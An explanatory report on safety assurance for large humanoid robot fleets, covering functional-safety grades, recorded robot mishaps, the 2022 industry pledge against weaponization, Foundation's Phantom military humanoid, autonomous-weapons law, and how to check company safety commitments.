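# Safety assurance for large fleets of general-purpose humanoid robots

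## What a fleet of general-purpose humanoids is and what assurance means

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms, a head-like part that carries cameras, and usually two legs. A general-purpose humanoid robot can move about and is built to do many tasks, so the same machine might unload boxes in the morning and wipe tables in the afternoon. Companies in China, the United States and Europe have begun series production of such robots. Some of these companies plan to put thousands or even millions of robots to work in factories, shops and homes, near people who know nothing about robotics, so they need good grounds for claiming that the robots will not hurt anyone.

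"General-purpose" is so far an aim more than an ability. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in mid-2026 that no humanoid could yet do generalized tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote controlled, according to a transcript published by AllMind. Musk had a reason to criticize his rivals, since he then promised that Tesla's robot, Optimus, would be the first. But even the aim makes safety hard, because a company that sells a robot for many tasks cannot list beforehand everything the robot will do or who will be standing next to it.

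A fleet is a large group of robots that share a design and software, and that one operator or maker can update or command remotely. A single update can therefore fix a fault in every robot overnight, or introduce one. Renting pushes the industry towards fleets of this kind. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes rental as a key business model and predicts dedicated platforms to manage and maintain the leased machines.

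### Balance and control

A two-legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only while motors in its ankles, knees and hips make constant small corrections. If it loses power, it falls. Some machines that the industry counts as humanoids avoid this problem by using wheels instead of legs. The Galbot G1, which Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) discusses alongside walking models, has two arms and rolls on four wheels.

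The other big difference from older robots is how the machine determines its movements. An engineer programs a traditional industrial arm, such as one that welds car bodies, with a fixed sequence of positions. The arm repeats the sequence thousands of times behind a fence that keeps people out of reach. Because the sequence is finite, the engineer can check every movement before the arm starts work.

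Many humanoid developers want to use a learned policy instead, which is a neural network trained to turn sensor data and instructions into movements. A common kind takes camera images and a request in ordinary language and outputs commands for the joints. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the network until the robot's behaviour comes close to the training examples or scores well in simulation, so nobody writes out the movements by hand.

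A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in mid-2026 contrasts "deterministic" industrial robots with "probabilistic" humanoids. The labels are a little loose, because a trained network can also give the same output whenever it gets the same input. But a camera in a busy kitchen never delivers the same picture twice, and nobody can list all the pictures in advance or work out from the network's weights how it will respond to each new one.

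### Hazard, risk and the grades of a safety function

The basic terms of machine safety long predate humanoids, and a motorised garage door can illustrate them. The heavy moving door is a hazard, which means a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A door that closes ten times a day where children play carries more risk than the same door on a locked warehouse, even though the hazard is the same. To reduce the risk, the maker adds a safety function, which is a function whose failure would immediately increase the risk. Here, a light beam crosses the opening, and a circuit stops and reverses the motor when something breaks the beam.

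The beam can fail harmlessly. If the receiver dies and the circuit treats this as a blocked beam, the door won't close, and nobody is hurt. But if a fault makes the circuit read "clear" all the time, the door still works normally, and nobody notices the fault until the door comes down on someone. Engineers call this a dangerous failure because the safety function can no longer protect people. Functional safety is the discipline of showing that safety functions work when needed, including after faults. Much of the work is detecting faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, for instance with a second receiver or a self-test each time before the door moves.

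PFHD is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Two international standards grade safety functions by their PFHD and by further conditions on the design. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. PL e and SIL 3 are the strictest grades normally used for machinery.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFHD) | Matching SIL |
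|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none |
| PL b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 |
| PL c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | SIL 1 |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | SIL 2 |
| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 |

These are very long times for a single machine. A light beam at the weak end of PL d, running day and night, would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. But a million robots that each work 2,000 hours a year add up to two billion hours, so a safety function at the weak end of PL d would fail dangerously about 2,000 times a year across the fleet. At the weak end of PL e, which is ten times stricter, it would fail dangerously about 200 times a year. A dangerous failure causes an injury only if someone is in the way before anyone notices the fault.

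The failure rate also doesn't measure whether the maker chose the right safety function. A sensor beam at knee height may work flawlessly for decades and still miss a toddler lying on the floor.

### What assurance has to deliver

Safety assurance is the argument, with supporting evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. A competent engineer could probably write this argument for the garage door in a few pages, because its use fits in one sentence and its hazards are few. The door also has an obvious safe state, which is the condition a machine must reach after a fault or a stop command so that it no longer endangers anyone. For the door, that means standing still with its motor off.

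Almost every part of that argument is harder to make for a general-purpose humanoid. "Many tasks, near people" describes the robot's intended use only vaguely. A walking robot falls when its motors are switched off, so it can't rely on the simplest safe state. The part that detects people may itself be a trained network. PFHD suits relays, sensors and circuits, whose failure rates engineers can estimate from tests and field data. It is poorly suited to errors that happen when no component has failed, such as the network mistaking a crouching child for a box.

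Research has covered these difficulties unevenly. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most concern physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, softening contact and coping with falls. Fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards, and Sárosi finds that the standards lag behind the technology. The gap in cybersecurity research matters particularly for fleets, because the ability to update or command every robot remotely is largely a cybersecurity matter.

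### Robots planned and robots built

Tesla has the best-known plans for mass production. On 21 October 2026 it announced that it had started making Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, in the space where it used to build two car models. Tesla told shareholders that these were its first production-quality robots. But Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) noted that the company's own capacity table listed the plant as being in its "initial ramp", and that Tesla published neither a price nor a count of robots built.

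Tesla's well-known figure of a million Optimus robots a year is the capacity of its production line. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that most of the equipment for that capacity is already in the building and that Musk expects output to climb towards 20,000 robots a week after a slow start. Musk aims to reach that rate by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla warned in its filing for the second quarter of 2026 that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

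Tesla will use the first robots off the line itself. It wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them for an internal programme in which they practise tasks and produce training data. Deliveries to outside companies should begin around the end of 2027. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Musk repeated roughly that schedule at the annual meeting in December 2026, when he said he expected a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027.

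Existing humanoid robots are overwhelmingly Chinese. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, a figure that GDN Online (2026) attributes to the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Other counts are higher. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 for the same six months, and a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts may differ partly because they define "humanoid" differently. Two of them also disagree about the market leader, AgiBot of Shanghai, with one reporting 8,400 robots and the other 9,700.

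Counterpoint's later figures, which Xataka reports, add more than 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, for a total above 38,000 in nine months. The firm counted about 16,000 for 2025, so makers had shipped about 54,000 humanoids in 21 months. Musk wants Fremont to produce more robots each week than the whole world shipped in that third quarter. Forecasters do not seem to expect this. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million shipments a year by 2030, and IDC (2026), another market research firm, expects slightly more. Both forecasts are about half the capacity of the Fremont line alone.

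Where the robots work matters as much for safety as how many there are. In the first half of 2026, shows and entertainment accounted for 33.6% of shipments, data collection and research for another 27%, manufacturing for 12.8% and warehouses for 4.9%. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that use in factories and logistics is still mostly experimental. Some of the humanoids in industry also work behind barriers. Robots from Agility, an Oregon company, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, much as welding arms have long been caged.

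Recent growth has come from public venues. In September 2026 AgiBot and the theme-park operator Chimelong began installing more than 300 robots in a park in Zhuhai, and Counterpoint thought the number across Chimelong's parks could reach about a thousand by the end of the year. Families visiting these parks may therefore get closer to a humanoid than workers at the car-parts factory do.

### The record of harm so far

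Makers of humanoids told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no case in which one of the robots had seriously hurt or killed someone. Reports of mishaps from then until early December 2026 describe no serious injuries either, but they do describe a fair number of blows and falls, most of which became known because someone was filming.

Two of the blows hit children at shows in China. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) reports that on 21 March 2026 a Unitree robot in Shaanxi Province spun round with its arms swinging and hit a boy in the face. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 5 June 2026) describes a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, where a kindergarten boy leaned in close and a robot's spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. He doubled up in pain but was reportedly not seriously injured. Local media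 identified the robot as a Unitree G1, a small model that weighs about 35 kilograms.

Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), a round-up from November, describes incidents involving adults. A Unitree robot kicked its own operator in the groin, and staff had to remove another robot from a Californian restaurant after it began to move erratically. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a robot on the shoulder, and it advanced on him, kicking and slapping, until two employees held it down. The round-up also includes a robot that pinned and clawed a Tesla engineer, but that machine was built to move aluminium parts and was not a humanoid.

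Other incidents damaged only machines. An Optimus toppled over at a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025. Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026. At the robotics conference IROS 2026, a G1 kicked a small hopping drone out of the demonstration area. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* (2026) notes that the footage does not show whether an operator, the robot's software or a balance reflex triggered the kick.

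Infobae attributes most of the documented cases to faults in software or calibration, but the Xinjiang kick does not fit that explanation. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If they are right, the robot performed its kick without malfunctioning, and no safety function stopped the leg when a child came within reach. As with the toddler under the light beam, a lower failure rate would not have protected the child.

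Viral clips cannot be used to estimate an accident rate, because people share videos of robots going out of control rather than of the many more that do nothing unusual. The makers' statement cannot be used either, because it covers only what they had heard about and omits how many hours their robots had spent near people.

Those hours are probably few, and they come from the wrong kind of use. Many of the robots shipped so far are light models for shows and laboratories, often with an operator close by. The shows mostly run preset routines, so they reveal little about how a learned policy behaves in an unfamiliar kitchen. Newer robots are also much heavier, some close to 200 pounds (90 kilograms), and Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal that one of these "can fall over and crush you". An injury that happens once in several million hours of work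 could easily be missing from the record of 2025 and 2026, but a fleet of a million robots would work that many hours in a day.

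## The line between a general-purpose robot and a weapon

A safety case for a fleet has to cover deliberate harm as well as accidents like the one in Xinjiang, where a robot kicked a boy. It must account for people who intend harm and for armies and police forces, whose work sometimes involves it. A maker that wants to exclude weapons from its robots' stated use needs a workable definition of a weapon. Forklift makers rarely have to consider this, but humanoid makers do because a humanoid's hands can grip nearly anything a person's can.

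### The letter of October 2022

The best-known attempt to draw the line is an open letter released on 6 October 2022 and signed by six organisations, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (Fortune, 2022). Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes about a year of discussion among them beforehand. The signatories were reacting to people who had bought robots on the open market, armed them and published the results. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot appeared in some of the videos of unauthorised modifications, according to Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*.

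*An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, published by Boston Dynamics, contains commitments of very different strength. The signatories promise unconditionally not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that makes such robots possible, and not to support anyone else who does. They promise to review customers' intended uses, but only "when possible". They promise to explore developing technical features that might reduce the risk, but not to fit them to robots. They concede that their commitment is not enough, and they ask lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

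The signatories also say they take no issue with "existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The wording supports a narrow reading, in which the signatories decline to criticise the drones and bomb-disposal machines that states already had but do not permit themselves to arm robots for governments. Their promise about their own robots contains no exception for government customers. On this reading, a signatory could sell an army an unarmed robot for inspecting pipes, but would break its promise if it mounted a gun on the robot.

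### Four premises and their weak points

The first of the signatories' four reasons is that these robots are widely available to the public. Low prices have since strengthened this point. Unitree's four-legged Go2 sells for about 1,600 dollars, and its humanoid G1 starts at 13,500. But cars and hobby drones are widely available too, and people have used both to kill. Wide availability also supports less than the signatories conclude, because it is a reason to be careful about selling to strangers and hardly applies to a machine that costs 150,000 dollars and goes only to armies.

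Remote or autonomous operation lets an attacker strike without being there, which reduces the risk of injury or arrest. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, however, thinks autonomous machines could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, as Ferguson (2025) notes. A machine has no life to fear for, so it could hold its fire for longer. His view is compatible with the signatories' concern, because he has disciplined armies in mind and they are worried about "untrustworthy people", whom no commander restrains.

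The third premise is that legs and hands let a robot climb stairs and open doors, so it can enter homes and workplaces that older machines could not. A police officer might answer that this is why a robot should go in first. The same ability would help a burglar or a rescue team, so the premise shows that the stakes are high, but not that every armed use is wrong.

Lastly, the signatories fear that armed robots will destroy public trust and with it the benefits of the technology. This is the most commercial of their four reasons, and they offer no evidence for it. People do buy cars from companies that also supply armies, and a firm that sells only to the military has little consumer trust to lose. Still, the worry seems well founded for a humanoid fleet, because someone who has seen a model holding a rifle on the news will find it hard to relax when the same model delivers a parcel.

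Together, the premises make a good case against selling armed robots to the public and against helping buyers arm their robots. They are much less useful for deciding what armies should do, which the signatories mostly did not address.

### Five criteria for a weapon

The signatories don't define "weapon", but they refer to "adding weapons to robots" and "the attachment of weaponry", which fits a robot dog with a gun bolted to its back. Attachment is one of five possible criteria for deciding whether a robot is a weapon. The others are what it was designed for, what people actually do with it, how badly it could hurt someone, and who commands it. The table applies these criteria to six cases.

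| Case | Designed as a weapon? | Weapon attached or in hand? | Used to harm or coerce? | Able to injure? | Who commands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military humanoid moving parts in a factory | Partly | No | No | Yes | A manufacturer |
| The same model posing with a shotgun | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Its maker |
| Show robot that kicks a child by accident | No | No | No | Yes | A show operator |
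| Unarmed robot told to pin someone down | No | No | Yes | Yes | A security firm |
| Bomb-disposal robot that police use to kill a gunman | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Police |
| Robot that a buyer has armed | No | Yes | Not yet | Yes | A private person |

Capacity to harm cannot distinguish a general-purpose robot from a weapon. Any humanoid strong enough for warehouse work can break bones, and so can a forklift. Capacity matters a great deal for setting limits on force and speed, but a definition of weapons based on it would include many ordinary factory machines.

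Design purpose is a good test of whether a missile is a weapon, because a missile has only one use, but it is a poor test for a platform with many uses. NDTV's *How China Leveraged US Funding To Turn Robot Dogs Into $9 Billion*, a Reuters report from August 2026, traces Unitree's most successful robot dogs to research funded by the US Army. One of the engineers on that research said the dimensions of the Go series matched those of his own robot almost "to the millimetre". Yet nobody would call a student's Go2 a weapon because the Army funded the research behind it. The test is even less useful when a company leases a model to factories and also sells it to armed forces, because the designers had the same intentions for the robot that stacks crates and the one that carries a rifle.

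Whether a weapon is attached to the robot is the easiest criterion to check, but it doesn't work well for humanoids. A robot dog has no hands, so someone has to mount a gun on it, and an inspector can see the mount. A humanoid can pick up a pistol made for people and put it down a few seconds later, without any modification to either. Extending the criterion to anything the robot holds would also classify every kitchen robot holding a knife as a weapon.

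The remaining criteria are use and command. A criterion based on use covers an unarmed robot that pins someone down, which the 2022 pledge does not. The signatories mention that people could use robots "to threaten, harm, or intimidate others", but they promise only not to weaponize them. The criterion also covers a case from July 2016, when police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a robot designed for bomb disposal. However, use becomes visible late, and a regulator would like to know before a robot hurts someone. The criterion therefore has to include preparation, which means arming a robot or training it to fire or to overpower someone.

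A rifle is a weapon whether a soldier or a robber holds it, though the holder's identity affects whether they may use it. Similarly, the letter's exemption for agencies that "uphold their laws" makes the signatories less likely to object to a police robot, but a robot that officers send to subdue a suspect is still an instrument of force. Governments also worry about who commands unarmed robots. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds, as Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports. Beijing called the ban protectionism.

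For safety assurance, the most useful dividing line is probably whether the operator intends the robot to use force against people, regardless of what it is holding. In ordinary machine safety, any injury counts as a failure. When an operator intends the robot to strike, shoot or hold someone, some injuries are intended, and the maker would have to show that the robot hurts only the right person, only on a lawful order and no more than necessary. A performance level doesn't cover any of these requirements. A maker can reasonably exclude such use from its safety case, but it must then explain what will prevent that use after the robots leave the factory.

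Some cases remain awkward. A care-home robot that blocks a confused resident from walking into traffic uses force on a person, though "weapon" would be an odd word for it. It still belongs on the same side of the line as the security robot, because someone has to decide in advance how hard it may hold on. If a buyer arms a robot, it is no longer the machine that the maker assessed, and most people would blame the buyer. But the signatories of the 2022 letter treated such buyers as foreseeable, so a maker that signed it can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen this misuse.

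### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, is the company that tests all five criteria at once. Its Phantom MK-1 stands about 1.75 metres tall, weighs about 80 kilograms and can carry 20 kilograms. In October 2025, OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers* described the firm as breaking ranks with the robot makers that had pledged not to weaponize their robots. It is fair to say that Foundation departed from the industry's position, but it broke no promise because it never signed the pledge letter.

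Foundation's founders have been open about wanting their robots to use weapons. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, was looking for his next business and settled on humanlike robots with weapons. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) opens with TIME's visit in February 2026, when a Phantom was holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16. In *Rise of the AI soldiers* (The Independent (Uganda), 2026), which reprints the TIME feature with additions, Mike LeBlanc, Foundation's co-founder and a former Marine, says the robot should be able to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". He says the human shape is practical because armies already own huge stocks of weapons and vehicles made for human hands. The same model was on trial in factories and dockyards from Atlanta to Singapore.

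In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for what the better reports agree were unarmed trials. TIME reported that the pair went initially to support reconnaissance at the front. Pathak later discussed the trials in an interview for Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). Bug's *Humanoidni roboti već se testiraju u Ukrajini, naoružane verzije moguće do 2027*, a Croatian account of that interview, lists the robots' tasks as moving supplies, scouting, and mapping and checking the insides of buildings, and adds that they had no combat role. Some headlines still presented them as combatants, including DefenseMirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026), though the article itself describes an evaluation.

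It is less certain that the robots got near the front. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* repeats the company's description of the pilot as the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment on it, and the Pentagon did not answer questions, according to The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*. In November, TecnoAndroid's *Foundation, stipendi saltati alla startup di robot di Eric Trump* reported that Craig Smith, an independent journalist who had followed the delivery, disputes this and says the robots got stuck at the Polish border. Asked about this, LeBlanc mentioned a pilot demonstration at an unspecified place and withdrew an earlier claim that the company had presented the robots to Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for defence technology. Foundation's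 account of lessons from the battlefield therefore rests largely on its own statements.

Foundation has spoken of research contracts worth 24 million dollars with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, for work that includes inspection, logistics and weapons handling, but federal spending records show no contract in its own name. According to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, several of the contracts came with Boardwalk Robotics, a Florida firm that Foundation bought in late 2024 and whose humanoid, Alex, became the basis of the Phantom. Others belong to a research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Foundation failed to pay its staff on 30 October. By November LeBlanc was putting the company's US military contracts at 70 million dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels*. He also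 described talks with the Israeli military about as many as 1,000 Phantoms, which would patrol tunnels under Gaza and might fight there, but no one has announced a purchase.

Armed versions are still a plan. Pathak told Euronews in July 2026 that he expected to start testing weapons on the robots "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that in November the company's defence work still focused on logistics, but that its developers did not rule out armed versions if the US military asked for them. Early production of the next model, the MK2, should begin in early 2027. A video from May shows that the robot was still far from ready. A person hands a Phantom a mortar round, and the robot lowers it very slowly over the tube before letting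 go.

Foundation responds to worries about control with a rule that a human makes the final decision on any use of force. The rule is sensible but may be hard to keep. The August 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* quotes CNBC's reporting that the robots "will need to make fully autonomous decisions in certain time-critical scenarios". Russian jamming cuts the link between Ukraine's drones and their pilots, so some drones now pick out targets and attack without a pilot. An armed humanoid that needs permission over a radio link can't use force when the link fails, and its owner will be tempted to let it act alone.

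### Soldiers' lives and the threshold for war

LeBlanc argues that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". Robots do not get tired or frightened, so he thinks they should show more restraint than a nineteen-year-old under fire, and no soldier dies when one is destroyed. Pathak adds that humanoids would be used for precise work inside buildings, where a bomb would kill civilians, since anyone who wants mass destruction has cheaper means. LeBlanc also expects large robot armies on both sides to deter war, as nuclear weapons do.

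The claim that robots can reduce soldiers' exposure to danger is hard to dispute, since a machine can carry ammunition across a field watched by drones in a soldier's place. But that is an argument for unarmed robots, and the machines already doing such work in Ukraine mostly have wheels or tracks. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) expects simpler wheeled machines to keep winning out because of cost and the limits of the technology. In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot that resembled a small tank, so the hope that a robot can take prisoners where a frightened soldier would shoot does not depend on a human shape. The claims about restraint and precision are predictions, and the product they describe fell over more than once during TIME's visit.

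Critics reply that the danger to their own soldiers helps restrain governments. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," says Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Ferguson's study of unmanned warfare, adds that reducing the number of combatants may increase the risk to civilians and make wars harder to stop. If that is right, lives saved in one battle could be lost in additional or longer wars. There are no data on humanoids to settle the question, but the critics can at least draw on decades of air and drone campaigns. The comparison with nuclear deterrence seems weak, because nuclear weapons deter by threatening whole populations, while in LeBlanc's own picture of "droid battles" the main losses are machines.

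A further objection is that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap" (NDU Press, 2020). When one kills the wrong person, the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer can each blame someone else. The same article accepts supporters' claim that such weapons are typically more precise. Foundation's rule would make the person who authorised the shot answerable for it, which would narrow the gap but not close it. TIME gives the example of a child who runs up holding open scissors. A soldier on the spot sees a child, while an operator who must decide in two seconds sees what the robot's cameras and software have picked out, possibly labelled "armed".

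Peter Asaro, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says that letting machines kill offends human dignity because they are not moral agents and will never understand what killing means. Someone who accepts this will reject an autonomous Phantom however accurate it becomes. The objection has less force against a robot that fires only when a person decides, which is perhaps why so much of the dispute is about whether Foundation's rule would hold in a real war.

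### Unitree and the Chinese military

Unitree faces more serious public questions than the other five signatories. It is also among the largest makers, and sold more than 5,500 humanoids and 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Reuters reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying People's Liberation Army troops on an exercise. Unitree has said its robots are for civilian use. It did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

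The footage shows a signatory's robot carrying a weapon, but whether Unitree broke its pledge depends on who armed the robot and what Unitree knew. If the army bought the robot through an ordinary dealer and fitted the weapon itself, Unitree did not weaponize it or, in any strong sense, support those who did. If Unitree's engineers helped, or if the company kept supplying the army unit after the broadcast, it broke the pledge.

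Washington has taken a harder line. *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military, which now has 188 names. The Pentagon called Unitree a contributor to China's defence industrial base. Dr. Web's *Unitree auf US-Militärliste* attributes the listing to Unitree's ownership, since its investors include Alibaba and Tencent, which are both on the list. On that account, the listing is not a finding about armed robots. It imposes no sanctions, but it bars the Pentagon from direct contracts with Unitree from 30 June 2026 and from indirect purchases a year later.

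For the other five signatories, a lack of scandal would be weak evidence that they kept their word, since the letter does not require anyone to publish the results of a customer review. The letter also did not restrain companies outside the group. An update to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) records that within two months a Chinese firm was showing a robot dog, armed with a machine gun, that a drone could set down on a roof or in a street.

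### Customer review and technical limits

High sales volumes make it hard for a maker to check how each buyer intends to use its robots. Unitree sold about 64 robots a day in 2025. At that rate, a review can amount to little more than a form on which the buyer ticks "research" or "inspection", and anyone planning to arm the robot will tick the same box. Even a buyer who answers honestly may later resell the robot to someone who arms it. A maker can review a few large customers more thoroughly, because it can visit their sites, ban armed use in the contract and question suspicious orders, such as a logistics firm asking for delivery to a barracks.

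Leasing helps further because the lessor still owns and services the robots and can usually see where they are, so it can take back a machine whose user breaks the terms. The growth of rental may therefore improve customer review more than the 2022 pledge has. Leasing doesn't help when a government breaks the terms, because it can keep the robots.

A maker could impose technical limits by training the robot to recognise firearms and refuse to hold them, restricting it to certain places, keeping a tamper-resistant record of what it did, or disabling it remotely. Recognising firearms is the most direct of these methods, and its problems illustrate the general difficulty. Suppose a million robots each pick up a thousand objects a day. A detector that mistakes one harmless object in a million for a gun would make the fleet refuse about a thousand drills, toys and similar objects a day, which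 owners could tolerate. Missing a real gun matters more, and someone can disguise a gun to avoid detection. The detector also wouldn't prevent attacks with knives, which a kitchen robot needs, or stop a robot from obeying an order to push someone down the stairs. Limits on weapon use therefore overlap with the wider problem of refusing harmful orders, where the instruction and the movement matter as much as the object.

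A software limit also lasts only as long as the maker controls the software. Research buyers often want to write their own control programs, and a robot that accepts those may accept one without the limit. If the robots have a remote off switch, an intruder who took control of its channel could shut down the whole fleet. Technical limits would probably stop a careless or impulsive user and slow down a determined one, but an army with engineers would get around them.

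### Law and diplomacy

If makers alone cannot keep their robots unarmed, laws are needed too, as the signatories said in 2022. When Bug reviewed the subject in July 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with humanoid or autonomous robots in war. The ordinary law of armed conflict applies to them, including the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians.

The main US rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than TIME's March 2026 summary of the policy, carried by The Independent (Uganda), which says automated systems may engage only after a human approves. An officer could arguably comply with the directive by approving a mission without approving each shot. If so, Foundation's promise of a human decision on force is stricter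 than the policy of the customer it hopes to supply, and the customer could ask it to relax the promise.

Political pressure has pushed the same way. The Biden administration launched a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which nearly 60 countries had joined by late 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. On 28 February 2026 he ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the AI company Anthropic, whose contract ruled out autonomous weapons that kill without human involvement. TIME noted that this restriction matched the government's own protocol, but that the White House refused to be bound by it.

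UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross have called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control". More than 120 countries supported the idea in March, but the United States, Russia and Israel were reluctant. Negotiators in Geneva were working on two tiers of rules. The first would ban systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or that pick out people by biometric data such as their faces. The second would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits on where and for how long they operate, and would require a switch that lets a person intervene at any time.

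Much depends on what counts as control. With a human in the loop, the machine may find a target but a person must fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. Foundation's stated rule keeps a human in the loop for the Phantom, so the lower tier would probably allow it. The upper tier might still cover an armed humanoid that runs on a learned policy whose behavior is hard to predict. Its maker would presumably answer that "inherently unpredictable" means something worse than "not fully predictable", and the negotiators would have to decide where to draw the line between the two.

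The talks deal with war, so even a strong treaty would not govern a police force that sends a humanoid to subdue a suspect, a security company that uses one to block a doorway, or a man who arms the robot he bought for his garage. Foundation has said it is in "very close contact" with the US Department of Homeland Security about using Phantoms to patrol the southern border. That would be law enforcement, and a patrol robot could frighten or restrain people without a gun.

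## Company safety commitments and how to check them

The 2022 weapons pledge covers only one way a humanoid might hurt people. Manufacturers have also made public statements about when their robots will be safe enough to sell, and people who will live or work beside these robots have to decide how much to rely on those statements.

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to do or avoid doing something in order to reduce the risk from its robots. The company must have control over whether it keeps the promise, and there must be something that would count as breaking it. Many reassuring statements do not meet this definition.

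If a robot maker says its emergency stop will be ready by next summer, that is a forecast, and missing the date makes the maker wrong but breaks no promise. "Our robot stops instantly" is a marketing claim about the current product that a tester could disprove. "We will not ship any robot until an outside laboratory has certified the stop" is a commitment. If the maker writes that sentence into a sales agreement, it becomes a contract term. The buyer can then sue for breach of contract, though a visitor hit by the robot usually can't. A legal duty binds the maker whatever it has said. For example, McCormack Law Firm's *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation* explains that California law protects workers who report unsafe conditions to their own managers.

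Forecasts are the most common statements robotics companies make about their plans. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk expected "low production" of Optimus by 2025 and "hopefully" high production in 2026, but Tesla's high-volume line started only in October 2026. His forecast was too optimistic, which is a reason to give his next date less weight but not to accuse him of breaking a promise.

Marketing claims are easier to check when a customer is willing to talk. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) found that BMW and Brett Adcock, chief executive of the Californian maker Figure, had given different accounts of the work Figure's robots were doing at BMW. BMW later reported that Figure's second model moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours over a ten-month pilot, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW also described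 extra safety barriers and partitions, so the pilot is better evidence that the robot can load sheet metal than that people can safely stand next to it.

### Five tests

A useful commitment is specific enough that a company could clearly break it. A commitment to a named certificate or a limit on force meets this standard, but "Safety is our top priority" does not. Outsiders must also be able to observe a breach. For example, they can't check a maker's promise to halt work whenever a limb hits too hard in an internal test, because they don't see those tests.

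A company that breaks a safety commitment should face a penalty, such as paying refunds, forfeiting a bond or losing a certificate that its customers require. Bad publicity also counts, but only if people learn of the breach, so a company can usually break a commitment without penalty when outsiders can't detect the breach.

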